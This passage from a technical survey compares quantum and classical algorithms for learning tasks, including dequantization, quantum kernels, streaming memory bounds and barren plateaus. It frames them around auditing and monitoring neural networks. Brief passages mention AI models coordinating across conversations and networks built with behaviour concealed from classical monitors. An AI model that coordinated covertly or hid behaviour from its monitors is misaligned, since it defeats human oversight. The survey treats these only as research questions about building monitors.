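The quantum row includes the factor of 1/ε for reading a number out of the final state. Bakshi and Tang regard this factor as unavoidable, except perhaps in sampling tasks.

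The complexity of the best classical algorithms grows as s², where s is the stable rank, while the quantum complexity grows as √s. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, October 2026) proves that no classical algorithm can narrow this quartic gap by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof. Earlier lower bounds on the classical complexity, such as those in *Lower bounds for quantum-inspired classical algorithms via communication complexity* (2024), grew only in proportion to s.

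The hard cases are linear equations whose matrix contains an n × n block of entries with a known magnitude but unknown signs, where s is proportional to n. The lengths and sampling probabilities don't depend on the signs, so each classical query reveals at most one sign. Many coordinates of the solution depend on all n² signs, so a classical algorithm needs about n²/log n queries to sample from the solution correctly, while a quantum algorithm needs about √n.

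The theorem does not cover anomaly scores, because it is about sampling from a solution vector and a score is a single number. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that single numbers can be easy to estimate even for their hard matrices. For one family of these matrices, a program can give the largest eigenvalue to within 0.01 without making any queries.

Researchers continue to dequantize other quantum algorithms. *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) does so for a quantum routine that chooses random features for a learning algorithm, again with a running time polynomial in the precision. *Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (2026) is closer to verification. It concerns quantum methods for constraint problems that had seemed to offer more than Grover's quadratic speedup. The paper gives classical algorithms that run in 2^((1−c)n) steps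 for some constant c > 0 under the same conditions, so the quantum advantage is at most quadratic.

### Performance in practice

Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues implemented the early algorithms in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) and compared them with direct calculation. They took 10,000 samples to estimate each coefficient. The error in the table is the median relative error of the solution's entries.

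| Data | Size | Condition number | Sampling method | Direct calculation | Error of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rank 5 | 40,000 × 20,000 | 5 | 2,470 s | 5,193 s | 9% |
| Share prices (S&P 500) | 475 × 475 | 22,300 | 114 s | 0.15 s | 74% |
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 611 × 9,724 | 181 | 156 s | 2 s | 71% |

The sampling method was faster than an exact calculation only on the artificial matrix, which had a very low rank and condition number. On the real data it was much slower and gave poor answers. Arrazola and colleagues also built artificial matrices with 2⁵⁰ rows and columns, far too large for direct calculation. With a rank and condition number of 3, the program took 4.3 hours and the solution was off by 41% on average. When both were 10, it took 29 hours and the average error was 414%.

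The algorithms still ran far faster than the theory suggested. For the rank-10 case, the proven bound was about 10²² operations. Newer algorithms have smaller exponents, but *Fast and Practical Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Solving Linear Systems* (2023) still described the high polynomial degree as an obstacle to practical use. Dequantized algorithms therefore matter mainly as evidence about quantum speedups. An engineer would usually do better with standard linear algebra, which is also what a quantum computer would have to beat.

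### Problems that resist the method

Sampling doesn't help with a matrix that has many equally important directions. A well-conditioned n × n matrix of full rank has a stable rank s close to n, so an algorithm whose running time grows as s² is no faster than reading all n² entries. If the matrix is also sparse, the quantum algorithm HHL avoids this problem because its running time does not depend on s.

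Chia and colleagues did not expect anyone to dequantize this case. Solving sparse linear equations in HHL's sense is BQP-complete, so a fast classical method would let classical computers efficiently simulate every quantum computation. Grønlund and Larsen (2024), in *An Exponential Separation Between Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Linear Systems*, proved a barrier without assuming that such simulation is impossible.

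One of Grønlund and Larsen's two proofs uses a maze made of two binary trees of height h, with their leaves joined by a random cycle and a random label on every node. A player starts at the root of one tree and has to find the root of the other, but can only look up the neighbours of a given label. A classical player who makes 2^(h/6) lookups almost always fails, while a quantum algorithm for a version with coloured edges needs only polynomially many lookups in h. Grønlund and Larsen turned the maze into a system of linear equations, so that a fast classical method for sampling from the solution would also find the second root. Sample access helps little here because each row has only three nonzero entries, which the player could read directly.

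The strongest of these lower bounds uses Simon's problem instead of the maze. It is n^(1/4)/(ln n)^(3/2) classical queries for n equations, while the quantum cost is about ln n × ln ln n. Ignoring constants, the classical bound exceeds the quantum cost only when n is above roughly 10¹⁹, though the true classical cost may be much higher than the bound.

Few datasets meet these conditions. HHL's exponential speedup also needs a small condition number, which Chia and colleagues note that typical datasets lack. Arrazola and colleagues are more optimistic about quantum algorithms because they think practical datasets are often sparse and high-rank. But their two real examples had condition numbers of 181 and 22,300.

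A separate objection is that sample-and-query access gives the classical algorithm too much information. *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (Cotler, Huang and McClean, 2021) illustrates this with two vectors of d entries, all equal to 1/√d except that the first entry of one vector is negative. A program with sample-and-query access finds that vector by reading the first entries. A quantum computer that receives only copies of quantum states encoding the vectors needs a number of copies proportional to d, because the states are almost identical. The classical algorithm is exponentially faster here because the two receive different information.

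Cotler and colleagues propose giving the classical algorithm only what it could learn by measuring the quantum states. Under that rule, quantum algorithms regain some of their exponential advantages, including one for principal component analysis. This is a good argument when the data come from a quantum experiment. For vectors held in ordinary memory, however, they accept sample-and-query access as a fair comparison, because building the sampling tree takes no more work than preparing the quantum states. They conclude that the quantum algorithms that have been dequantized offer no exponential speedup in that setting. A monitor for a classical neural network would also work with vectors held in ordinary memory.

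### Activation data

Whether sampling works on a network's activations depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the activations' correlation table fall. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the k-th largest eigenvalue as proportional to k^(−α) and places the transition from widely spread to concentrated variation at α ≈ 1.2. *Spectral Lens* (2026) cites earlier work that found a few dominant directions in language models' representations and slowly decaying tails in their activation spectra.

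There are also theoretical reasons to expect a power law. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives one for the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input, from the fact that a few tokens are very common and most are rare. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette and Xiao, 2026) proves that a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function largely preserves the exponent α of its input when α is above 1. Trained weights are not random, so this proof only makes it plausible that the power law persists through the layers of a trained network.

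The next table shows the effect of different exponents for activation vectors of length 4,096. The condition number is for the data table A, so it is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

| α | Stable rank | Variance in the top 10% of directions | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 31% | 8 |
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 74% | 64 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 88% | 147 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 99.9% | 4,096 |

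A steep spectrum lowers the stable rank but raises the condition number, so how well the sampling method works depends on the kind of score. It works well for a monitor that uses only the strongest directions. At α = 1.2 the stable rank s is 4.6, so s² is only 21 and the proven fourth-power gap hardly matters. An engineer can find the strongest directions from a modest random sample of activations, without a QRAM or even a sampling tree.

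Liu and Rebentrost's first score has a different weakness on such data. When the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1, only the first 12 directions have eigenvalues above 0.01 at α = 1.2. A quantum or classical detector that tolerates an error of 0.01 therefore cannot reliably distinguish directions in which normal activations vary slightly from those in which they never vary.

The Mahalanobis distance does distinguish such directions, because it gives the most weight to those with the smallest eigenvalues. This makes it hard to dequantize. With α = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps, while the quantum formula gives about 3,200 QRAM lookups. The quantum computer therefore keeps a very large polynomial advantage over the sampling algorithm, but not over the direct classical calculation, which takes a graphics chip well under a millisecond. At an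 optimistic microsecond per lookup, the quantum computer would take about 3 milliseconds, and it would need a QRAM that holds all the training activations.

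## Proven quantum advantages in learning

Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum recommendation algorithm lost its exponential speedup to a better classical algorithm, which nobody had proved impossible. For some other learning problems, researchers have proved that no classical algorithm can match the quantum one. Each proof applies to a learner that receives a particular kind of data, such as labelled examples, physical quantum systems, or a stream too large to store. Someone auditing a neural network usually has its weights or its activations, and can run it on any input. A proof is relevant to auditing only if the problem stays hard for a classical learner with that much access.

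### Labels built on discrete logarithms

Liu, Arunachalam and Temme (2020), in *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning*, constructed a classification task that a quantum computer can learn from ordinary labelled examples. The task uses the powers of a number g, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. For p = 11 and g = 2, the powers run through every number from 1 to 10:

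| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. The hidden rule labels one half of the exponents + and the other half −. A learner sees only the numbers and their labels, and the labels look random (1 is −, 2 is +, 3 is −, 4 and 5 are +). A learner who can compute the logarithms can put the numbers in order of exponent. The labels then form two solid blocks, and the learner only has to find where they meet.

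Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time, and no published classical algorithm does. Liu and colleagues proved that if no such classical algorithm exists, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing on a classification task built from discrete logarithms. Their quantum learner labels at least 99% of new examples correctly. The proof uses Blum and Micali's theorem that predicting which half of the range a logarithm falls in, even slightly better than chance, is as hard as computing the logarithm.

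The quantum computer only measures how similar two numbers are. It turns x into an equal superposition of x, xg, xg² and so on, a run of numbers with consecutive exponents. With runs of four, 2 becomes a superposition of 2, 4, 8 and 5, and 4 becomes a superposition of 4, 8, 5 and 10. These runs share three of their four numbers, so the similarity of 2 and 4 is (3/4)², or about 0.56. The runs for 2 and 9 share no numbers, so their similarity is 0. A classical support vector machine then finds the boundary from these similarities. According to *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026), later work extended the advantage to similarities computed from small parts of the quantum state, which are easier to measure.

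The advantage depends on an unproven assumption about classical algorithms. Researchers also widely believed the 3SUM and shortest-path conjectures until October 2026.

If the assumption holds, an auditor will not find this rule in a classical network's behaviour, because a network that labelled the numbers correctly would itself be a fast classical method for computing discrete logarithms modulo p. However, a program can easily produce numbers with a known label by choosing the exponent first and then computing the power. Someone could therefore build a network whose outputs all come from the + block, and those outputs would look random to a classical monitor but not to a quantum one. Like the cryptographic behaviours discussed earlier, this one would be deliberately concealed, and there is no reason to expect it to arise from ordinary training.

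### Learning from quantum experiments

*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) proved exponential advantages without assuming that any computation is hard. The learner studies a physical system that repeatedly produces the same unknown quantum state.

A qubit has three basic measurements, X, Y and Z, each with the result +1 or −1. Making one measurement destroys the information the others would have given. For n qubits, a measurement pattern assigns X, Y, Z or nothing to each qubit, and its result is the product of the individual results. There are 4ⁿ patterns, or about a trillion for 20 qubits. In the task that Huang and colleagues tested, one unknown pattern has a strongly biased result and all the others average zero. After the learner finishes measuring, someone names two patterns, and the learner has to choose the biased one.

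A conventional experimenter measures one copy of the state at a time and has to choose the measurements without knowing the pattern. This takes on the order of 2ⁿ copies, however much classical computing is available. An experimenter with a quantum memory can store two copies and measure them together. X and Y can't both be measured on a single copy, but it is possible to measure both whether two copies agree on X and whether they agree on Y. One joint measurement shows whether the copies agree on each of the possible patterns. In the experiment, the biased pattern averaged +0.95 or −0.95, so without noise two copies agree on it 95% of the time and on any other pattern 50% of the time. A few dozen pairs are enough to tell the biased pattern from another for any n.

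Huang and colleagues ran this on up to 40 qubits of Google's Sycamore chip, half for the system and half for the memory. They prepared the unknown states on the chip itself, so the demonstration did not study an outside system. A classical neural network, trained on simulated data from smaller systems, interpreted the results. At 10 or more qubits, their method of measuring one copy at a time could not reach 70% accuracy within 5,000 experiments. The joint method reached it with fewer experiments than even a perfect conventional method would need, although 3% to 7% of qubit readouts were wrong. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) proves that an advantage can persist even when the quantum device is noisy and uncharacterised and the conventional one is ideal.

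Huang and colleagues also proved an exponential advantage for finding the principal component of an unknown state. Tang's method doesn't remove this advantage because, as Cotler and colleagues pointed out, a physical state doesn't offer sample-and-query access.

These advantages come from the limits on measuring quantum systems, which don't apply to activations that are already stored as numbers. Loading the activations into qubits would introduce those limits, and quantum memory would only partly overcome them.

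### Periodic neurons

*Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) studied a target that looks more like part of a neural network. The simplest version is a neuron that outputs cos(2πw·x), where x is a list of d inputs and w is a hidden list of d weights. The general version adds a few such waves whose frequencies are multiples of the first wave's frequency.

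Ordinary training does badly on this target. Suppose the inputs follow independent bell curves with standard deviation 1, and the learner guesses weights v at a distance r from w. If the weights are large, the average squared error is almost exactly 1 − exp(−2π²r²). The error is 0.18 at r = 0.1 and 0.993 at r = 0.5. At r = 1 it differs from 1 by only 3 parts in a billion, so the learner can tell almost nothing from it about which way to move. If 20 weights each lie between 0 and 10, there are about 10²⁶ boxes of side 0.5 to search.

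For inputs drawn from bell-shaped distributions, Lewis and colleagues proved that every gradient-based method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the smaller of d and the squared length of w. They proved a similar bound for a somewhat broader class of methods, which learn from averages of the label multiplied by a chosen function of the input. Neither theorem covers all classical algorithms. Other researchers have proved that no efficient classical algorithm can learn these functions when the labels are slightly noisy, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, but their result applies to a different range of parameters.

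The quantum learner uses quantum examples, which are superpositions of all inputs paired with their labels. The target repeats every 1/wⱼ along input j, so a version of the period finding in Shor's algorithm can recover the weights one at a time. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the shape of the wave. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to d. The inputs can follow a bell curve or certain other distributions, as long as the distribution is wide and flat enough.

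If the target function is unknown, producing quantum examples means loading classical examples into superposition, and Lewis and colleagues expect the loading circuit to grow exponentially with d. They suggest instead using a function that is already known but poorly understood, such as a trained neural network. An auditor who has the weights can build a coherent oracle for the network and use it to produce quantum examples, with the goal of finding a simpler description of what the network computes. For a model with ten billion parameters, each example would take about three trillion gates, at the earlier estimate of 300 gates per multiplication.

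But an auditor who has the network can choose its inputs, which the gradient-based learners in the proof cannot do. This makes the cosine problem easy on a laptop. The auditor sets the j-th input to 0.05 and all the others to 0. If wⱼ is 3, the output is cos(0.942), or 0.588, and inverting the cosine recovers wⱼ. One run per weight is enough if the weights are known to be positive and below 10. Quantum period finding keeps an exponential advantage over classical algorithms that choose their inputs when the values within a period look unrelated, as they do in factoring. A cosine is smooth, so a few nearby values are enough to determine its frequency.

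Trained networks probably also lack the right kind of periodicity. Lewis and colleagues cite some evidence of periodic structure in the features of large language models, but their algorithm needs an output that repeats along each input coordinate. A language model's input is a list of tokens whose numbering is arbitrary, so a repeating pattern in those numbers would have no obvious meaning. If an internal feature repeats, for example with the last digit of a number or the day of the week, an auditor can vary the number or the day and look for the period in the recorded activations.

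### Classifying a stream with little memory

Zhao and colleagues at Google Quantum AI, Caltech and other institutions introduced quantum oracle sketching, the streaming method described earlier, in a 2026 paper. They proved that it can train a linear classifier, or find the main direction of variation in a dataset, with a number of qubits polynomial in the logarithm of the dataset's size. A classical machine needs exponentially more memory to perform as well from the same number of samples.

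A small example shows how a quantum computer can encode a table from random samples. Suppose the table has four addresses with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, and the computer receives 400 samples, each giving a random address and its value. The computer starts with an equal superposition of the addresses, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Whenever a sample's value is 1, it rotates the phase of that address by 180° × 4/400, or 1.8°, and then discards the sample. Each address appears about 100 times, so the phases of the second and fourth addresses rotate by about 180° in total, which flips the sign of their amplitudes. The final state is approximately (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which encodes the table.

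The counts vary randomly by about 9, so each rotated phase is typically wrong by about 16°. These errors are as likely to be positive as negative, and they mostly cancel when averaged over random streams. The remaining error is proportional to N/M for N addresses and M samples. With random rotations in general, the error can grow as N²/M, which would remove the advantage. Zhao and colleagues avoid this larger error because each of their rotations affects only one address.

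Other routines convert phases into amplitudes and give access to tables of real numbers. The computer then uses quantum linear algebra to prepare a state that encodes the classifier's weights. Repeated measurements of such states produce a small classical model, which can label new data points with few nonzero features.

### Why the memory proof needs no assumption

The proof limits how much information a classical machine can carry from one part of the stream to the next. It starts with a hidden table of N bits and a question about the whole table. Mathematicians can prove how many classical queries, Q_C, it takes to answer such a question, as in the black-box results above.

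Zhao and colleagues spread each useful piece of information across blocks of about N noisy samples, so the machine has to store information from one block and combine it with the next. A machine with S bits of memory carries at most S bits across each boundary between blocks. Over M samples it crosses about M/N boundaries and so carries at most about S × M/N bits. This total must be at least about Q_C, so S must be at least about N × Q_C/M.

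A quantum algorithm that makes Q queries needs about N × Q² samples. With the same number of samples, the classical machine therefore needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For example, if Q_C is 10¹⁰ and Q is 10, it needs at least about 100 million bits.

Zhao and colleagues used a problem called Forrelation to get an exponential gap. The basic version asks whether one yes-or-no function is strongly correlated with the Fourier transform of another. In a version that chains more than two functions, a quantum algorithm still needs only a constant number of queries, while a classical one needs almost N. Aaronson had suggested in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that Forrelation might be an ingredient of a machine-learning speedup that nobody could dequantize. The last step of Zhao and colleagues' proof converts Forrelation into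 classification and dimension reduction.

The argument counts bits of memory, not steps of computation, so a faster classical machine doesn't help. It would hold even if classical computers could efficiently simulate quantum ones. The bound on S allows a classical machine to use less memory if it sees more samples. But for data whose distribution changes over time while the underlying answer stays the same, Zhao and colleagues showed that a classical machine with less than about D^0.99 memory needs more than polynomially many samples, where D is the number of features. These lower bounds were proved for specially constructed data, and a real dataset may be much easier to summarise.

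### Tests on real data

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the memory saving on four real datasets: film reviews, gene activity in single cells, newsgroup posts and chemical compounds. Because the quantum algorithm provably converges to the exact solution, they computed that solution classically and used its accuracy as the quantum score. They didn't run the algorithm on a quantum computer or simulate the full circuits, which would have needed about 60 error-corrected qubits. They simulated oracle sketching only on small tables, with up to about 1,000 rows or entries, where the errors closely followed the predicted scaling. In the abstract they posted on Google's research site, they used the word "validate" for the tests on real data, while the current version has "provide evidence for".

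Classifying N data points with D features each takes 2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4 qubits, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column and the brackets mean rounding up. For 50,000 reviews (N), 100,000 words (D) and s = 30,000, this is 55 qubits.

*Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) applies the method to graphs. It estimates that the method needs about a million times less memory than methods that store the data, and about 10,000 times less than classical streaming, counting each qubit or stored number as one unit. By that count, 60 qubits would replace about 60 million stored numbers (240 megabytes at four bytes each) or 600,000 (2.4 megabytes). A phone has enough memory for either. The proven gap would matter in practice only for far larger datasets.

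### Why less memory does not mean less time

Zhao and colleagues proved a quantum time advantage only on changing data, and only over classical machines with too little memory. A classical machine with enough memory to hold the data can be as fast as the quantum computer.

In practice, the quantum method might also need many more passes over the training data than the classical streaming methods, which settled after tens of passes. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a simple measurement scheme needs about 10⁸ passes to detect a signal of size 10⁻⁴. For 50,000 reviews, that is 5 × 10¹² samples, which would take 58 days at one microsecond each. They warn that such estimates may be far too pessimistic, because a correct label doesn't require an accurate simulation of the whole circuit. Markidis found some support for this in a DNA-matching test, where a simulated version picked the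 right family 99% of the time while its similarity scores were still inexact.

Markidis also identified two requirements for running the method on a live stream. The quantum state has to survive the whole stream, including any time spent waiting for data, and each new sample has to control a computation that is already running. Most current quantum computers run circuits prepared in advance. If a classical computer collects the samples and compiles the circuit beforehand, it needs memory to store the circuit, and the proven saving no longer applies.

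A member of the team wrote in the Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that observing this advantage would also require a universe-scale dataset and processing time. They added that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

### Whether memory limits a monitor

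Memory rarely limits a network monitor. The 67-megabyte correlation table from the earlier example is small compared with the model, whose ten billion parameters take 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single table of correlations across all 40 layers would take about 107 gigabytes, which a server with several graphics chips can hold. Keeping only the 100 strongest directions would reduce that to about 66 megabytes.

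One proven quantum memory advantage applies to a problem that closely resembles monitoring. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi et al., 2026) describes a problem in which one party holds a vector and sends a message to another, who has to decide whether the vector lies in a given subspace or entirely outside it. A monitor does something similar when it checks whether an activation vector lies within the normal directions. For a vector of 2ⁿ entries, the message requires on the order of n qubits or 2^(n/2) classical bits. This gap is exponential, but for 4,096 activations the message is 12 qubits or 64 bits, ignoring constants.

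Memory could matter for a monitor that looks for faint patterns across millions of conversations, such as coordination between copies of a model. If a service processes a trillion tokens a day, a single layer with 4,096 activations produces about 4 petabytes of data a day at one byte per activation. A monitor that kept only running averages would miss a pattern that depends on details from widely separated conversations. Data with such a pattern resembles the hard streams in the proof, but nobody has shown that a real monitoring task has their structure. A quantum computer would have to handle about 12 million tokens a second to process every token.

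A monitor may also need to answer at a particular moment, for example to stop a harmful action before it happens. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the algorithm controls when it queries the data. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) proves exponential memory advantages for related problems, including one with a similar constraint to the monitor's. In that problem, requests arrive as part of the stream, so the algorithm has to keep a finished quantum state ready at all times while it builds new ones from the incoming data.

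## Whether variational quantum circuits can be trained

The quantum algorithms with proven learning advantages were designed around a known structure, such as a hidden period. The designer of a network monitor usually doesn't know what structure to look for. A variational circuit is meant to find it through training. It is a quantum circuit with adjustable parameters, which a classical computer tunes on data. These circuits can be short enough for current hardware, but few are proven to work, and many become harder to train as qubits are added.

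### From data to a gradient

A variational circuit turns data into a loss (a number that training tries to make small) as follows:

1. Encode the data, for instance by rotating one qubit per feature through an angle equal to the feature's value. A rotation by x turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes cos(x/2) and sin(x/2).
2. Apply rotations with adjustable angles, along with fixed gates that entangle the qubits.
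3. Measure a chosen quantity, such as +1 if the first qubit is 0 and −1 if it is 1, and average the results over many runs.
4. Compute the loss from these averages on a classical computer, choose new angles, and repeat.

With one qubit, one feature x and one adjustable angle θ, the circuit's average output is cos(x + θ). Suppose x is an activation that is normally about 2. Training on normal data to push the output towards 1 moves θ to about −2. A normal activation then gives an output close to 1, while an activation of 3.5 gives cos(1.5), or about 0.07.

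To choose new angles, the classical computer needs the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each angle. For a simple rotation, the output f is always a sine wave in θ, so two points half a wave apart determine the slope exactly:

f′(θ) = ½ × (f(θ + π/2) − f(θ − π/2)).

At x = 2 and θ = 0, the two outputs are −0.909 and 0.909. The slope is −0.909, so θ should decrease. Mitarai and colleagues proposed this parameter-shift rule, and *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware* (Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues, 2018) extended it to more kinds of gate. The large shift matters because every output is a noisy average. Estimating the slope from two points only 0.01 apart would multiply the noise by 200, so it would take 40,000 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

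The rule needs two averages for every parameter, so a circuit with 1,000 angles needs 2,000 averages per gradient. At 10,000 runs per average, that is 20 million runs for a single data point. A classical neural network gets all its slopes from one backward pass, called backpropagation, which reuses stored intermediate results. Schuld and colleagues point out that a quantum computer can't store its intermediate states this way, because measuring them disturbs the computation.

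### Barren plateaus

*Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) identified a more serious problem with circuits whose angles start at random values, as the weights of a neural network do. If such a circuit is deep enough to match the averages and variances of a completely random quantum operation, the slope of the training landscape along any parameter averages zero, and its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. With many qubits, the landscape is therefore nearly flat almost everywhere.

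They checked this by simulating circuits of up to 24 qubits, with layers of random rotations and fixed entangling gates. The variance roughly halved with each added qubit. If this continues, the variance at 50 qubits is about 2⁻⁵⁰, and a typical slope is its square root, about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The average of N results of ±1 has a random error of about 1/√N, so reducing the error to the size of the slope takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, runs. The table assumes a million runs per second and ignores constant factors.

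| Qubits | Runs to detect one slope | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 10¹² | 13 days |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 36 years |

With far fewer runs, the estimated slopes are mostly noise and the optimiser moves at random. Slopes can also vanish in deep classical networks, but a classical computer can calculate a slope of 10⁻⁸ by keeping a few extra digits, while a quantum computer has to estimate it from measurements with random outcomes.

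Small experiments provide little evidence about this problem. *Operator Learning with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports smooth training on up to 15 qubits but warns that this guarantees nothing at larger sizes. Its circuits were also shallow, and at 15 qubits, estimating each slope would take only about 33,000 runs even on a full plateau.

Optimisers that don't use slopes don't solve this problem. Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues explain in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (2024) that these optimisers compare the loss at different points, and on a plateau those differences are exponentially small too. Steeper regions can exist around good solutions, but they take up an exponentially small share of the landscape, so a random starting point is almost never in one.

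### What makes the landscape flat

Researchers went on to find plateaus with several apparently separate causes. Ragone, Bakalov and colleagues (2023), in *A Lie Algebraic Theory of Barren Plateaus for Deep Parameterized Quantum Circuits*, brought them into one formula. In its simplest case, the variance of the output over random angles is

Var = P(ρ) × P(O) / D.

D is the number of independent directions in which the circuit can move a quantum state by combining its gates. P(ρ) and P(O) measure how much of the input state ρ and of the measured quantity O lies within those directions. The formula holds for deep circuits when ρ or O lies entirely within those directions.

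A circuit that can perform every operation on n qubits has D = 4ⁿ − 1. If O is a product of ±1 results, as in McClean and colleagues' simulations, P(O) is 2ⁿ, and P(ρ) is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for any noiseless input. The variance is then 1/(2ⁿ + 1). It roughly halves with each added qubit, so a circuit this flexible becomes untrainable as n grows.

Less flexible circuits can also have plateaus. Suppose a circuit only rotates each qubit separately, and we measure the first qubit. If that qubit starts out unentangled, the variance is 1/3, no matter how many other qubits there are. If it starts out maximally entangled with the others, its results are 50–50 whatever the rotation, and the variance is zero. The variance also depends on what we measure. If all n qubits start out unentangled and we multiply their ±1 results, the product has n independent factors, each with variance 1/3, so its variance is 3⁻ⁿ,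 or about 10⁻²⁴ for 50 qubits. This case falls outside the formula's conditions, but *Showcasing a Barren Plateau Theory Beyond the Dynamical Lie Algebra* (2023) extends the theory to cover it.

Hardware noise can also cause plateaus. In a simple model that Larocca and colleagues describe, each layer has a probability p of replacing the state with a completely random one, so after L layers the signal is multiplied by (1 − p)^L. For p = 1% and 500 layers, 0.7% of the signal is left, and detecting a slope takes about 23,000 times more runs than without noise. This kind of noise flattens the whole landscape, including the area around the best solution, so a good starting point doesn't help. Some other kinds of noise, such as qubits decaying to 0, can make plateaus milder.

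*How to find expressible and trainable parameterized quantum circuits?* (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every circuit design, whether the circuit will have a plateau as it grows. The proof constructs families of circuits that have a plateau exactly when a given computer program never halts. A designer can still test a particular circuit by checking whether the variance exceeds a chosen tolerance, which takes a number of runs polynomial in the inverse of the tolerance, according to *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026).

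### Why trainable circuits are often easy to simulate

Researchers have found many circuits that provably have no barren plateau. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that the structure keeping these circuits trainable usually also lets a classical computer do the same job.

In their argument, the loss is an overlap between the input state and the measured quantity traced backwards through the circuit. Each has 4ⁿ coordinates, and when both are spread over all of them, their contributions to the loss mostly cancel, which produces the plateau. The known remedies confine the traced-back quantity to a set of coordinates that grows only polynomially with n. A classical computer can store those coordinates and calculate the loss directly.

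In a shallow circuit with five layers of gates between neighbouring qubits, for example, at most ten qubits can influence the result of measuring one qubit. A classical computer needs to simulate only those ten, which takes 1,024 amplitudes, however many qubits the circuit has.

The classical computer also needs the input state's coordinates. If the state comes from a complicated circuit or a physical experiment, only a quantum computer may be able to supply them. In that case, the quantum computer measures the coordinates in an initial round, and the classical computer then does all the training. Activations encoded with one rotation per qubit don't require this round, because the classical computer can calculate their coordinates with simple trigonometry.

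Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 families of plateau-free circuits and found a way to simulate each one classically, though some of the methods first need data from a quantum computer. The methods work at every setting of the angles for six families and at most settings for the other five. They present these cases as evidence and do not claim that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate.

### Pauli propagation

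Pauli propagation is one of the main simulation methods, and it carries out the backward tracing literally. It represents the measured quantity as a sum of Pauli strings, the X, Y and Z measurement patterns described earlier, with I for a qubit that isn't measured. Rudolph, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Pauli Propagation*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with the measured quantity, for example ZI, which means "measure Z on the first of two qubits".
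2. Go through the gates from last to first. Each rotation has a Pauli string G of its own. If G and the current string P have different letters (other than I) at an even number of positions, P stays as it is. Otherwise P splits into cos θ × P + sin θ × P′, where P′ is a new string.
3. Merge identical strings and discard those that are unlikely to matter.
4. At the start of the circuit, add up each remaining string's average on the input state.

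Rudolph and colleagues work backwards through a circuit with three rotations. The last rotation has G = XI and an angle of 0.3, so it splits ZI into 0.96 ZI + 0.30 YI. The middle one has G = IX and changes neither string. The first has G = ZZ and an angle of −0.8. It leaves ZI unchanged but splits YI, so the sum becomes 0.96 ZI + 0.21 YI − 0.21 XZ. If both qubits start as 0, ZI averages 1 and any string that contains X or Y averages 0, so the circuit's output is 0.96. The calculation needed three strings, while splitting at every gate would have produced eight.

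On large circuits, the method saves most of its work in step 3 by dropping strings with small coefficients and strings with many letters, which rarely contribute to the result. On 50 qubits there are about 10³⁰ Pauli strings, but only 530 million have five letters or fewer.

*Classically Estimating Observables Of Noiseless Quantum Circuits* proves that, for circuits with sufficiently random layers, the method reaches any fixed error in polynomial time on all but a small fraction of them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every output on a plateau is close to the average, so a program that always printed the average would also be accurate most of the time. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) found that this kind of simulability can result directly from the concentration of outputs. Training depends on the unusual settings where the output is far from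 average, and the theorem guarantees little about those settings.

Practical results are better evidence. According to Rudolph and colleagues, researchers have used Pauli propagation to simulate a 127-qubit IBM experiment and large quantum convolutional networks, a popular plateau-free design. They also describe a version that compiles a circuit once and then evaluates it quickly for new angles, so that all of the training can run on a classical computer. *Simulating Quantum Circuits With Arbitrary Local Noise Using Pauli Propagation* (PRX Quantum, 2026) proves that typical circuits can still be simulated in polynomial time under any local noise that isn't coherent. The method still fails on some circuits. *The cost of simulating classically tractable quantum circuits and dynamics* (2026) explains that the number of strings can grow exponentially, and that dropping the long ones is safe only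 if their contributions are small.

### Possible exceptions

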